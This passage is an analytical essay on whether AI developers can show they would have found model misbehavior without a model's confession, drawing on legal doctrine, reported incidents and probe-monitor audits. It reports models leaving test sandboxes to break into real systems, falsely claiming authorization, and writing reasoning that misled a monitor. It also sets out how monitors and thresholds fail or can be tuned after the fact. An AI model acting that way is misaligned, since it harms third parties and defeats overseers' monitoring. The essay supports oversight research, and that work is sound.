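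*Murray* also suggests that letting the scheduled scan go ahead would avoid most of the guesswork. The U.S. Supreme Court observed that it would make no sense to admit the body because an abandoned search would have found it, but exclude it if the search had continued and succeeded. Suppose a transcript is due for scanning on Friday and the model confesses on Wednesday. The developer can still run Friday's scan with the frozen monitor, and reviewers who have not seen the confession can work through the flags in their normal order. If they find the misbehavior, the developer can cite an actual discovery. By the reasoning in *Murray*, that discovery could count as an independent source even though it came after the confession, as long as the confession affected neither the scan nor the review. If the misbehavior is dangerous, the developer may have to act before Friday, but it can still complete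 the scan for the record.

### When the evidence comes from an immunized report

The detective in *Nix* broke the law, whereas a developer that invites a confession and promises leniency has done nothing wrong. Courts have disagreed about whether inevitable discovery applies in that situation, most clearly in litigation over the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez*.

The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska at 12:07 a.m. on March 24, 1989, and spilled eleven million gallons of oil. Nineteen minutes later its captain, Joseph Hazelwood, radioed the Coast Guard to report the grounding and the leak. Federal law required an immediate report. It also barred prosecutors from using the report, or information obtained by exploiting it, against the person who made it, except in a prosecution for lying. Alaska prosecuted Hazelwood anyway, and a jury convicted him of negligently discharging oil.

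The state first claimed an independent source by dividing the radio message in two. It conceded that the words about leaking oil were immune, but argued that a different law, which gave no immunity, had required the words about running aground. The appeals courts rejected this argument. A developer who split one confession into protected and unprotected sentences would be unlikely to do better.

Courts disagreed about whether inevitable discovery applies to immunized evidence. In *Hazelwood v. State* (1992), the Alaska Court of Appeals held that it does not. Courts exclude unlawfully obtained evidence mainly to deter police misconduct, and excluding evidence that police would have found lawfully adds little deterrence. But they exclude immunized evidence to keep the government's promise, and that reason still applies even if the government would have found the evidence anyway.

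In *State of Alaska v. Hazelwood* (1993), the Alaska Supreme Court reversed that ruling. It noted that the U.S. Supreme Court had not directly addressed the question, but thought the reasoning in *Nix* answered it, because immunity should not leave the state worse off than it would have been without immunity. Justice Compton dissented on this point. He argued that the government had used information from the report, and that speculation about other ways of getting it could not change that. He also noted that nobody had been looking into the grounding when Hazelwood called, whereas the Iowa search had begun before Williams said anything.

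If a developer's promise covers anything a confession leads to, the Court of Appeals' view fits it better. A model would reasonably read that promise as including evidence the developer might have found some other way. A developer that wants to rely on inevitable discovery should therefore say so in the promise. Congress made a similar choice openly in 1990, when it rewrote the oil-spill law to protect only the report and no longer the information derived from it.

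Alaska could use the doctrine, but not for everything. When the case returned to the Alaska Court of Appeals, in *Hazelwood v. State* (1996), the judges noted that some federal courts require an investigation to be under way before the violation, while others accept an established routine. They followed the second, more lenient approach, but warned that prosecutors could almost always find witnesses to say, with hindsight, that they would have discovered the evidence. If courts accepted such assurances, the exception would apply so often that the rule would have little effect.

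Most of the evidence passed the test, because the Coast Guard tracked tankers leaving the port and would have investigated one that went silent. The trial judge also found that the Coast Guard would have discovered the grounding by 12:45 a.m. The time mattered for the blood and urine samples taken from Hazelwood that morning, because traces of alcohol fade. The traffic controller on duty and his supervisors believed the controller would have called the ship by then. But he acknowledged the timing was up to him, and no procedure set a deadline for calling or specified what to try first. The appeals court called the timing speculative and would not treat discovery of the samples as inevitable.

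Stored transcripts don't fade, but a developer may still want to claim that it would have found the misbehavior before releasing the model, or before the model's next round of training. A sealed rule requiring reviewers to read every flag within 14 days would support that claim. Testimony that reviewers usually read flags quickly would have the same weakness as the traffic controller's testimony.

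## Scans designed after the discovery: Anthropic's 2026 transcript reviews

In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that Claude had broken into real organizations' computer systems during security tests, in some cases months earlier. It had searched for such incidents because OpenAI had just disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic was in much the same position as a developer that has read a model's confession, although no model had confessed and no promise of leniency was at stake. It knew roughly what had gone wrong, designed a search to find it, and afterwards tested which of its monitors would have caught it.

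### Seven weeks of searching

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic began reviewing its own security tests on July 23 and identified three incidents the next day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organizations before publishing its findings on July 30, and neither had noticed anything.

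In each incident, Claude was attempting a practice hacking exercise, and Anthropic had told it that it had no internet access. But a configuration error had left a connection open, and Claude broke into real organizations' systems.

The July search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. In a longer assessment that September, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had wanted to disclose quickly and had relied on an "agentic search", in which an AI agent does the searching. Staff found the missed transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. These transcripts included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

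Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. A first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, to Claude for review. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident on September 9, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, and said METR would investigate all four over an initial eight weeks.

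### What the searches could find

Anthropic learned from OpenAI's disclosure to look for evidence that a model had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed. The first stage of the larger scan used the same idea, which was a sensible way to cut 481 million transcripts down to a number that Claude could review. But it also means that the result covers only one kind of misbehavior. A model that quietly sabotaged code inside a properly sealed environment would have left no web addresses behind, so its transcript might never have reached the second stage.

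The larger scan found all four incidents again, but this is also not very informative because its designers already knew about them. A search is better tested on a case its designers haven't seen. The January incident was such a case for the July search, which missed it because the search had left out the transcript, not because it had misjudged the transcript.

Suppose Claude had confessed to the January incident on July 31. Anthropic could have argued that it would have found the incident anyway, because it had just searched its security tests for exactly this kind of event. That would have been wrong, because the search had already finished without covering that incident. After a confession, though, a developer could fix the search, find the transcript and sincerely believe that the original version would have found it too. A list of the 141,006 runs searched, sealed on July 23, would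 disprove this by showing that the January run was not among them.

Anthropic would have had a better argument. On July 30, a day before the imagined confession, it had publicly announced that it was "in dialogue" with METR about an outside review that would include access to all the transcripts, though this did not commit it to a schedule. Preparing for that review actually turned up the missing runs.

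Anthropic later tested whether the models would have confessed if asked, by stopping copies of the transcripts at various points and inserting questions. Opus 4.7, which had attacked a company it recognized as real, said it had authorization 75% of the time when asked. When the researchers then asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that it had none. Claude Mythos 5, whose behavior worried Anthropic most, often admitted early in its run that it might be affecting real systems, but did so much less often later. It admitted possible harm in 13% of answers to ordinary questions and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read. The researchers do not consider this effect large, but it suggests that what a model expects to happen to its answer can affect whether it confesses.

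### Which monitors would have caught the incidents

Anthropic tested four kinds of monitor on the first three incidents. Results like these can show that a developer would have found misbehavior anyway only if the monitor existed before the incident, has not changed since, and was due to run on those transcripts. A similar claim in *Nix* depended on a search that was already under way.

| Monitor | Result on the three incidents | Did it exist beforehand? | Is it unchanged? | Was it due to run? |
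|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live blocking monitors | Catch this behavior "reliably" | No | Does not arise | No |
| Fable 5's cyber classifiers | Would have blocked all three | In public use by June 12, after the earliest incidents | Not established | No |
| Auto-mode classifier | Would have blocked two | Not established for the version tested | Not established | No |
| Offline monitor | Would have flagged two | An earlier version by April, the tested one probably later | Probably not | No, though Anthropic did review a sample of test runs |

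Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a live classifier that the company built after the incidents to monitor tests. If a model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly gets online, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A monitor built in response to these incidents should catch them. Its success is encouraging for future tests but has no bearing on whether the old incidents would have come to light.

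Fable 5 is a Claude model that Anthropic released to the public with classifiers that block help with cyberattacks. Anthropic withdrew it on June 12 after a government order, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. The classifiers may therefore be older than the June incident, but there is no public evidence that they existed in January or April.

What the classifiers flagged matters more than their date. They flagged all three transcripts within the first 7,000 tokens (words or word fragments), while still processing the instructions for the exercise and before Claude had done anything. Anthropic thinks they were probably reacting to the description of a hacking exercise. It then tested them on Claude's actions alone, and each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, many of them from before Claude had reached the internet.

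Anthropic leaves these classifiers off during security tests because they flag so much. If they had been on and had flagged all 141,006 runs, six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, would have belonged to the three incidents. The classifiers would have prevented the incidents only by stopping the tests. That is useful protection against a customer who wants help with an attack, but it wouldn't have identified the six runs that went wrong.

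The auto-mode classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks each action the agent proposes and blocks dangerous ones. It would have blocked 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident and 55% in the Opus 4.7 incident, but only 7% in the incident involving an unreleased research model. Anthropic suggests the last figure was low because that run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise and because the classifier is instructed not to block the intended activity of such exercises. An engineer who knew about the incident would be tempted to rewrite that instruction, and a flag from the rewritten version would be very weak evidence.

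The offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the fact, is the closest to what a developer would want to seal. In its first stage, a prompted Claude Opus 4.8 looks mainly for catastrophic sabotage, though Anthropic also relies on it to catch unusually reckless behavior. A second stage filters the results. Anthropic had described offline monitoring of its coding agents in April, but the version it tested probably did not exist at the time of the incident involving Opus 4.7, one of the models that misbehaved, because that version runs on a newer model.

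This monitor flagged about half of the actions during the attack in the Opus 4.7 transcript, but about 1% in the Mythos 5 transcript. Mythos 5 had kept writing in its reasoning that everything around it was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the instructions, the actions and their results, the flag rate rose to about 50%. The monitor's model had not changed, and Anthropic mentions no new prompt or threshold. The rate rose because the monitor received different parts of the transcript, so the manifest should also record which parts are included.

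The Mythos 5 run contained about 1,880 actions, so the 1% would be roughly 19 flags. Fable 5's classifiers end a session after a single flagged turn, so 19 flags would be more than enough under that rule. Yet Anthropic judged that the offline monitor would probably have missed the incident. There must be a further rule or filter between the flagged actions and human review. A developer that left it out of the seal could later report the same 19 flags as either a miss or a catch.

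The research model eventually realized that it had broken into a real company's system, wrote this in its reasoning, and stopped. Anthropic thinks the offline monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not noticed and stated the harm it was doing. So the monitor's success depended on something very close to a confession. A developer that promises not to use confessions would have to say whether the promise covers admissions in a model's reasoning. If it does, a flag like this one is not an independent source, even if the developer sealed it months earlier.

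All four monitors fail the last of the three conditions, and Anthropic admits the same about its monitoring in general. Its work on internal agents had "missed" evaluations, especially those run in other companies' environments. It monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

That sample is the best remaining argument that the company would have found the incidents on its own. The four incidents spanned seven runs. A random 1% sample of runs would have had a 1 − 0.99^7, or about 7%, chance of including at least one of the seven, and a 10% sample would have had about a 52% chance. The automated review would still have had to flag the run, and a person would have had to understand what had happened. Anthropic's accounts of the incidents don't give the sample size, so these figures only show how much the chance of including one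 of the runs depends on it.

### Casar's objection

On August 10, Rep. Greg Casar and 21 House colleagues sent Anthropic a letter asking it to publish its logs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They also asked whether it had learned of the incidents only through the review that followed OpenAI's disclosure, and whether it had been monitoring the models at the time. Anthropic replied on August 24.

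In a second letter, on September 2, Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, wrote that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested "Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught these incidents on their own". The company had assured him that the safeguards on its public models "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents". Casar answered that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate this claim while the company withheld the logs.

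Both sides have a point, partly because they are answering different questions. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards to measure what its models could do without them. Its assurance is about whether a customer could get Claude to behave like this, and the later tests broadly support it. Casar was asking how the company would have found out. The record favors him on that question, and Anthropic nearly conceded it two days before his letter, when it published an admission that its monitoring had missed evaluations.

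In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) raised a similar objection to the company's August Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose. Anthropic argued in its report that its automated monitoring would probably reveal serious misalignment. Thezvi replied that the monitoring had not revealed these incidents until events at OpenAI prompted a search. This objection doesn't depend on the number of runs, but the post exaggerates the scale by treating all 141,006 runs as having had open internet access. Claude could have had access in that many runs, but may not have had it in every one.

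Casar also asked whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in the test environments before July 23, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. He had reason to ask, because by his account OpenAI's report on its own incident acknowledged that an internal team had seen the models communicating without authorization as early as late May, and that nobody had escalated it. A sealed flag from May would have proved that OpenAI had the evidence in time, but not that the company was about to act on it.

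He wanted full answers by September 15. Anthropic's September 9 assessment supplied part of what he had asked for, including disclosure of the fourth incident, results of follow-up experiments and the full Mythos 5 transcript. Outsiders can now run their own monitors on that transcript, but they would also need the versions of Anthropic's monitors in use at the time to check what those monitors would have done.

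In the same assessment, Anthropic changed its mind about what the transcripts showed. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models believed their surroundings were simulated. In the August letter, Congress questioned whether the models' written reasoning was enough to support that conclusion. By September, after re-running parts of the transcripts and examining the models' activations, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and their behavior reckless. It said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

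The transcripts were the same in July and September. A developer that had sealed them, along with every monitor's score, could still have described them first as an accident and later as misbehavior. To show that it recognized misbehavior before a confession, a developer also needs to seal its reviewers' conclusions.

### 133 million exchanges without a classifier

Anthropic's August Risk Report also disclosed a more basic failure, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes in detail. In May 2025 Anthropic began releasing models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

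The cause was a setting that Anthropic intended only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so nothing the classifiers would have flagged reached a reviewer. When the company discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent in those eleven months. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from people whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

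The harm was probably small. But the risk assessment Anthropic published in February, while the gap was still open, did not consider the contractor platforms. The company has since raised its estimate of the risk its models posed at that time from "very low" to "low". It also now thinks it more likely that it has other undiscovered gaps of this kind.

These classifiers look for misuse by people, not misbehavior by the model, but a monitor of the model could fail in the same way. If Anthropic had frozen the classifiers perfectly in May 2025, with a hash for every file, the prompt and the threshold, every hash would still have matched in April 2026. The setting that kept the classifiers from running could easily have been in other software that nobody thought to include in the manifest. A sealed list of flags from the contractor platforms would have been empty, just as if the classifiers had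 read everything and found nothing.

The later scan used a different monitor, Sonnet 5 with newly written instructions, so its 1,197 flags don't show what the original classifiers would have flagged. Running a frozen copy of those classifiers over the stored transcripts could show that. The result still could not support a claim that Anthropic had known, or was about to find out, what was in the transcripts.

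### Proving that the monitor ran

A developer that wants credit for its monitoring therefore has to prove coverage, meaning that the monitor processed every transcript it was supposed to. The sealed record needs an entry for every transcript, including those with low scores, but the entries alone can't prove that none are missing. In the earlier example, the developer sealed scores for 10,000 transcripts, and an outsider could not tell whether the model had produced 10,000 or 12,000 that month.

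The total number of transcripts has to come from a source other than the monitor. The servers that run the model could hash each transcript as they store it, and the developer could seal the list of hashes every day, before anyone knows which transcripts will matter. Anyone could later compare that list with the monitor's scores. On the contractor platforms, the comparison would have shown that about 12 million exchanges a month had no score. A complete list of test runs would also have helped with the July search, since Anthropic could have checked it for runs that the AI agent had skipped.

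This works only if no single setting can switch off both lists. In Anthropic's case, one setting disabled both the blocking and the log that might have revealed the problem. Billing records might be a good second source, because a company has its own reasons to keep them complete.

Checking a sample of transcripts would take less work than comparing whole lists, and it would catch large gaps. If 1% of transcripts have no score, an outsider who picks 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300). If only one in 10,000 is missing a score, the chance drops to about 3%. The runs that mattered in 2026 were rarer still, seven in well over 141,000, so an outsider checking that no such run went unscored would want to compare the full lists. The developer could allow this without revealing any transcripts, since the lists contain only hashes.

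A broken monitor could still score every transcript, for instance by giving each one 0.02. To detect this, someone outside the monitoring team could regularly send through a few test transcripts that the frozen monitor is known to flag. The sealed record should then contain those flags. If Anthropic had sent one such message through the contractor platforms each day, the first missing flag would have exposed the problem in May 2025.

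## An activation probe with a locked alarm threshold

Proving that a monitor processed every transcript helps only if outsiders also know which monitor it was. An activation probe is the easiest kind to specify exactly, because a simple one consists of a few thousand numbers and short instructions for using them. But small changes to those instructions can change whether the probe flags a transcript, and a probe that ranks cases very well may still miss almost all the cases it should flag at the threshold its developer has locked.

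### From activations to a flag

The simplest kind is a linear probe. Its input is one layer's activations, which form a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The developer chooses which tokens the probe uses, such as all of them or only the last.

Developers often normalize the activations next. They subtract each vector entry's average and divide by its typical spread, both measured on the training examples. Recalculating those averages later on newer transcripts would change the scores even if the probe's weights stayed the same.

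The probe then multiplies each entry by a weight fitted in training and adds up the results, which gives one number per token. Pooling combines these into a single number for the whole text. The simplest method is to average them, as in the linear probe that Kramár and colleagues tested on Gemini:

score = σ(b + (1/n) Σ w·x_j)

Here x_j is the vector for token j, n is the number of tokens, w holds the weights, b is a constant, and σ keeps the score between 0 and 1, as before.

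Suppose a text has ten tokens, b is zero, and the weighted sums are −2 for the first eight tokens and 4 for the last two. The average is −0.8, which σ turns into a score of 0.31. Kramár and colleagues also tested a running average in which each new token counts for half, and used its highest value. On the same ten tokens, that value is 2.5 and the score is 0.92. At a threshold of 0.80, only the running average raises a flag, although the activations, weights and threshold are the same.

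### What the manifest has to list

A manifest therefore needs more than the weights and the threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), an October audit of activation probes, gives an unusually detailed list of frozen settings, including the exact version of the test environment, the moment at which the probe reads the activations, the numerical precision, and the random seeds. A manifest for a probe that looks for misbehavior would need at least the following.

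| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The monitored model's checkpoint (a saved copy of its weights), or stored activations | Retraining the model changes what the probe reads |
| The transcript's formatting, and the point at which the probe reads it | A different template gives the model different tokens |
| The layer, and whether the count starts at zero or one | Gao's "layer 14" counts from zero, so it is the fifteenth |
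| The tokens used and the pooling method | They can reverse the result, as in the example above |
| Normalization values, weights, constant and numerical precision | They determine the score |
| The threshold, and whether a score equal to it raises a flag | They determine the flag |
| The innocent cases used to set the threshold | Others can check the false-alarm rate |
| The training examples | Others can check whether the confessed transcript is among them |
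| What counts as one case | A monitor may score messages, attempts or whole tasks |

Freezing a monitor also means keeping settings that look like mistakes. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested a published detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of known examples. For one model, the detector's settings take the two sets of activations from neighboring layers, which looks like an off-by-one error. They kept these settings and reproduced the published scores.

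The list of training examples is easy to overlook. Gao found that 207 of the 969 test requests in a published dataset also appeared in its training set. Leaving them out barely changed the results. The same check, run on hashes, could show whether anyone had trained a probe on the transcript that a model later confessed to.

### When the monitored model changes

A developer that learns of misbehavior from a confession will probably want to retrain the model. Retraining leaves the probe's files unchanged, but the retrained model produces different activations for the same text.

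*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured the effect using AUROC, the most common summary of how well a probe works. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen guilty case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Duan trained probes for four purposes, such as spotting harmful requests or personal information, on two small open models, then kept the probes frozen while putting the models through twelve common kinds of update. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of the combinations tested. Fine-tuning, which is further training, lowered it by that much in 43–54% of combinations, and about one in seven ended up below 0.70, which Duan considers unusable.

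The damage depended heavily on the probe's purpose. Across all updates, 57% of the combinations involving personal information had a large drop, compared with 8% of those involving the distinction between safe and unsafe requests. Even a small drop in AUROC can matter at a strict threshold. For probes for high-stakes requests, AUROC fell by a median of only 0.014, but the share of cases caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

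The updated models usually still contained the information the probes needed. In a sample of 42 combinations, new probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that needs no labelled examples, a formula that translates the updated model's activations back into the old form. It fixed all 111 cases that needed fixing. This would help a working safety system, but fitting the formula after the sealing date would count as retuning a sealed probe.

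The developer has to keep either the old checkpoint or the activations. Gao measured 4 to 41 mebibytes of activations per text from one layer, depending on the text's length. At that size, the activations for a million transcripts a month would take up roughly 4 to 43 terabytes. A probe that uses only the last token needs far less, about 14 kilobytes per transcript for the 7-billion-parameter model in Gao's agent tests.

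Stored activations would let an outsider recalculate scores without access to the model, and would avoid the small numerical differences that appear when a model runs twice. But they only work for probes that use the layer they were taken from, and the outsider has to trust that the activations came from the right model and transcript. Storing both the activations and the model checkpoint would be safest, because someone could then regenerate a sample of the activations and compare them with the stored ones.

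### A high AUROC and no detections

AUROC summarizes performance across every possible threshold, but a developer has to choose one, usually a strict one. Suppose 8 of 100 innocent cases score higher than every guilty case, and the other 92 score lower than every guilty case. AUROC is then 0.92. But a threshold that flags no more than 5 of the innocent cases has to be higher than all the guilty scores, so the probe catches none of the guilty cases.

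Gao found something very similar in practice. The audit covers four tasks:

- spotting high-stakes conversations, using the dataset from McKenzie and colleagues
- predicting whether a small Llama model will refuse a request, before it has written anything
- predicting whether an AI agent will obey malicious instructions planted in the results of its tools, using a benchmark called AgentDojo
- predicting whether an agent will fail a task in business software, using ST-WebAgentBench

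For each task, Gao trained the monitors on one set of cases, used a second set to choose thresholds, and measured the results on a third. The thresholds were meant to keep the false alarm rate below 5% or 10%, with 95% confidence. For the two agent benchmarks, Gao fixed the whole procedure in advance, ran the test once and did not replace failed runs. The other two analyses are weaker evidence because Gao had already seen results on the same data.

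| Task | Monitor | AUROC | Caught at the 5% setting | Caught at the 10% setting | Actual false alarms at the 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | Text and activations | 0.957 | 64% | 74% | 2.3% |
| Refusals | Text and activations | 0.935 | 72% | 78% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | Activations, last token | 0.803 | 2 of 38 | 20 of 38 | 18.7% |
| AgentDojo | Activations, averaged | 0.922 (per attempt) | 0 of 38 | 4 of 38 | 0% |
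| ST-WebAgentBench | Activations, last token | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

The first two monitors were useful, and adding activations to the text clearly helped at the 5% setting. But neither monitor reached the 80% detection rate that Gao had set as a minimum.

On AgentDojo, the probe that averaged activations had an AUROC of 0.922, yet at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the planted instructions. Part of the gap arises because Gao calculated AUROC over single attempts but set the threshold over whole cases, each of which the agent attempted ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if any of its harmless attempts raised a flag. As with the 20 monitor variants earlier, more attempts mean more chances for a false alarm. If each of ten harmless attempts has an independent 5% chance of raising a flag, the case has about a 40%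 chance of counting as a false alarm. Keeping the rate for whole cases below 5% therefore requires a much higher threshold.

The 10% setting failed in the opposite direction. The last-token probe raised false alarms on 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%, and a monitor that combined text and activations did so on 20.0%. If the test cases had been like those used to set the threshold, the probability of 14 or more false alarms from the last-token probe would have been about 0.2%. The agent's tasks differed between the two sets, and the threshold evidently did not produce the intended false-alarm rate on the test tasks, even though nobody had tampered with it.

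The AgentDojo test had 38 guilty cases, fewer than the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance, and Gao labelled the result insufficient instead of running more. The probe caught none of the 38, which is still compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%, so it was weak at that setting but not necessarily useless.

Gao also recalculated the results using only one attempt per case. At the 10% setting, the text-only monitor caught from 5% to 94% of guilty cases, depending on which of the ten attempts was used. A developer who could choose the attempt after a confession could defend almost any claim about what its monitor would have caught.

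This matters most for claims of inevitable discovery. An AUROC of 0.92 is very little help in determining whether a probe would have flagged a particular transcript. That requires the transcript's own score and the threshold in force at the time.

### How many innocent cases a threshold needs

Gao set no threshold for ST-WebAgentBench because there were too few innocent cases to support one. The minimum follows from a short calculation.

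Suppose a developer wants no more than a share α of innocent cases to raise a flag, and accepts a probability of at most δ that its threshold will break this limit. It scores m innocent cases and takes the highest score as its threshold, the strictest choice its data can offer. Now imagine the score that exactly a share α of all innocent cases would exceed. The threshold is too low only if all m cases happened to score below that point. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so if the cases are independent, the probability that all of them do is (1 − α)^m. The developer needs

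(1 − α)^m ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − α), which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For α = δ = 0.05, the result is 58.4, so the developer needs 59 innocent cases. With the same δ, a 10% limit takes 29 cases and a 1% limit takes 299.

Gao had 23 cases. For a 10% limit, the probability that all 23 would score below the score that 10% of cases exceed is 0.9^23, or about 8.9%, which is more than the 5% chance Gao was willing to accept. For a 5% limit, the corresponding probability is about 31%. With 23 cases, the strictest limit that keeps this probability within 5% is roughly 12%.

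The test runs alone produced 2,237 scored actions. Actions from the same type of task tend to resemble one another, so counting each one as a separate case would greatly overstate the evidence.

Without a threshold, the monitor never raises a flag, so its false-alarm rate is zero. Gao reports this as a decision not to run the alarm rather than as a success, and a developer should do the same.

A developer with more innocent cases can set a lower threshold. For AgentDojo, Gao had 100 and could use the second-highest score for the 5% limit and the fifth-highest for the 10% limit. A threshold that 10 of the 100 cases exceeded would have left roughly even odds that the true false-alarm rate was above 10%. The formula also assumes that future cases will resemble the ones the developer collected. The AgentDojo threshold was based on enough cases, but its false-alarm rate was still nearly twice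 the limit.

### A correction on the record

The guarantee holds only if the probe flags scores strictly above the threshold. If software rounds scores to two decimals, for example, many innocent cases may have scores exactly equal to the threshold, and flagging them all could exceed the limit.

Gao's threshold file, saved before the AgentDojo test, set the alarm to trigger for scores "at or above" the threshold. Gao later changed the rule to "above" and disclosed the change as a correction made after the test. The numerical thresholds stayed the same, and no test score equaled one, so the correction changed none of the monitor's decisions. Others can use the supplementary files to recalculate the thresholds and decisions from the saved scores, but not to reproduce those scores from the original model.

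Developers could correct sealed monitors in much the same way. They would leave the original entry in place and add a dated note giving the old rule, the new rule, the reason for the change, and every transcript whose flag changes. A correction that changes no flags does no harm. But if a correction flags a transcript just after a model has confessed to misbehaving in it, outsiders should go by the original rule, even if the new one is sensible.

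### Choosing the cut-off afterwards

A blood test or questionnaire gives each patient a number, much as a probe scores a transcript, and someone has to choose the cut-off for a positive result. In *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection*, Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008) studied the effect of choosing it after seeing the data, using simulated tests whose true accuracy they knew. At the best cut-off, the test correctly identified 84% of ill people and 84% of healthy people. When they instead chose whichever cut-off worked best in a sample of 40 people, both figures appeared to be about 90%. With 200 people, they appeared to be 86%. The chosen cut-off partly fits the accidents of the sample, so it looks better there than it would elsewhere.

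Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in real patients. For *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, they drew thousands of random samples from the records of 44,503 people. Choosing the cut-off after seeing each sample's results overstated the share of depressed people that the questionnaire caught by 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100, and by 1.8 points in samples of 1,000. A cut-off fixed beforehand gave the correct share on average.

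These errors are modest, but adjusting the threshold after a confession could produce a much larger one. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold to 0.70 to catch the confessed transcript would give an apparent detection rate of 100% based on a single transcript.

A small change in the threshold can greatly change how many attacks a detector catches. In one test by Tehabsim and colleagues, a detector caught 11% of one type of attack when its false-alarm rate was 5.4%, and all of them when the rate was 7.6%. A developer could easily present a change of that size as routine maintenance.

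They also tried changing the detector's reference examples, the known prompts with which it compares new ones. On a version of Llama 3, the detector originally caught 0.2% of these attacks. After they replaced 200 harmful examples with ones resembling these attacks, it caught all the attacks, but its average detection rate for eleven other types fell from 79% to 73%. Replacing the same 200 with ordinary harmful examples made no difference. On another model, Mistral, the attack-like examples lowered detection of both this attack and the others.

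*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studies groups of accounts that secretly work together to copy a model by collecting its answers. It labels any result "oracle" if the threshold came from the test data, to distinguish it from results whose thresholds were set in advance. One detector caught 93–100% of one kind of campaign with oracle thresholds. With the best thresholds that Khilar could set in advance, its false-alarm rate was 5% instead of the intended 1%. Developers could usefully adopt the same label for anything they calculate after a confession.

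### Why developers should still retune

A developer should still update its working monitors, because the traffic they process keeps changing. Khilar set thresholds once, using early weeks of data, so that monitors would fire in 1% of innocent weeks, but they fired in 12% of later innocent weeks. Those monitors analyzed users' questions rather than a model's activations, but probes have the same problem.

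Tehabsim and colleagues tested a linear probe on four models, using 200 curated prompts to set its threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. On two collections of real conversations, the actual rates were 12–20% and 15–26%. Resetting the threshold on real conversations reduced false alarms to about 3–5%, but the average detection rate fell from 77–95% to 40–71%. The first threshold had made the probe look better than it was. They conclude that the data used to set a threshold is part of a detector's configuration, which is a good reason to include it in the manifest.

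Changing the threshold isn't always enough. Kramár and colleagues trained their Gemini probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. The linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks hidden in long prompts. An attack of 1,000 tokens contributes only a thousandth of the average in a million-token prompt, so it barely changes the score. The version that used a running average missed only 2% of the long attacks, but it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. A more elaborate probe trained directly on long prompts missed 1.3% of the attacks but cost 22 times as much to train. A company that discovered such a gap but kept the old probe to preserve a clean record would make its users less safe.

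A developer can allow for drift by sealing the rule for updating a threshold as well as the threshold. It might commit to resetting the threshold every Monday so that it would have flagged 1% of the previous eight weeks' transcripts. Later thresholds would then follow from a decision made before any confession, and an outsider with the sealed scores could recalculate each one. When Khilar tested a rule of this kind, one detector kept its false-alarm rate at 0.7%, but the others' rates ranged from 2.9% to 14.2%, so a developer needs to test its rule before sealing it.

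Such a rule can also miss a problem that grows slowly while the threshold is being set. When Khilar simulated a campaign that grew slowly during the eight weeks used to set the threshold, every detector became much worse at catching it, because the campaign had become part of the monitor's baseline. A model whose misbehavior increased gradually could have the same effect. Sealing a second threshold that never changes would help reveal this, since the number of transcripts above it would keep rising.

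No rule written in advance could have told Google's engineers to replace averaging with something better, so the developer has to seal a change like that as a new version with its own date. Suppose it seals an improved probe in June, after a confession in May. The new probe's flags could count as independent evidence if the model confesses to something unrelated in July. Whether they count is less clear if the July confession is about the same kind of misbehavior, because the developer may have learned what to look for from the first one.

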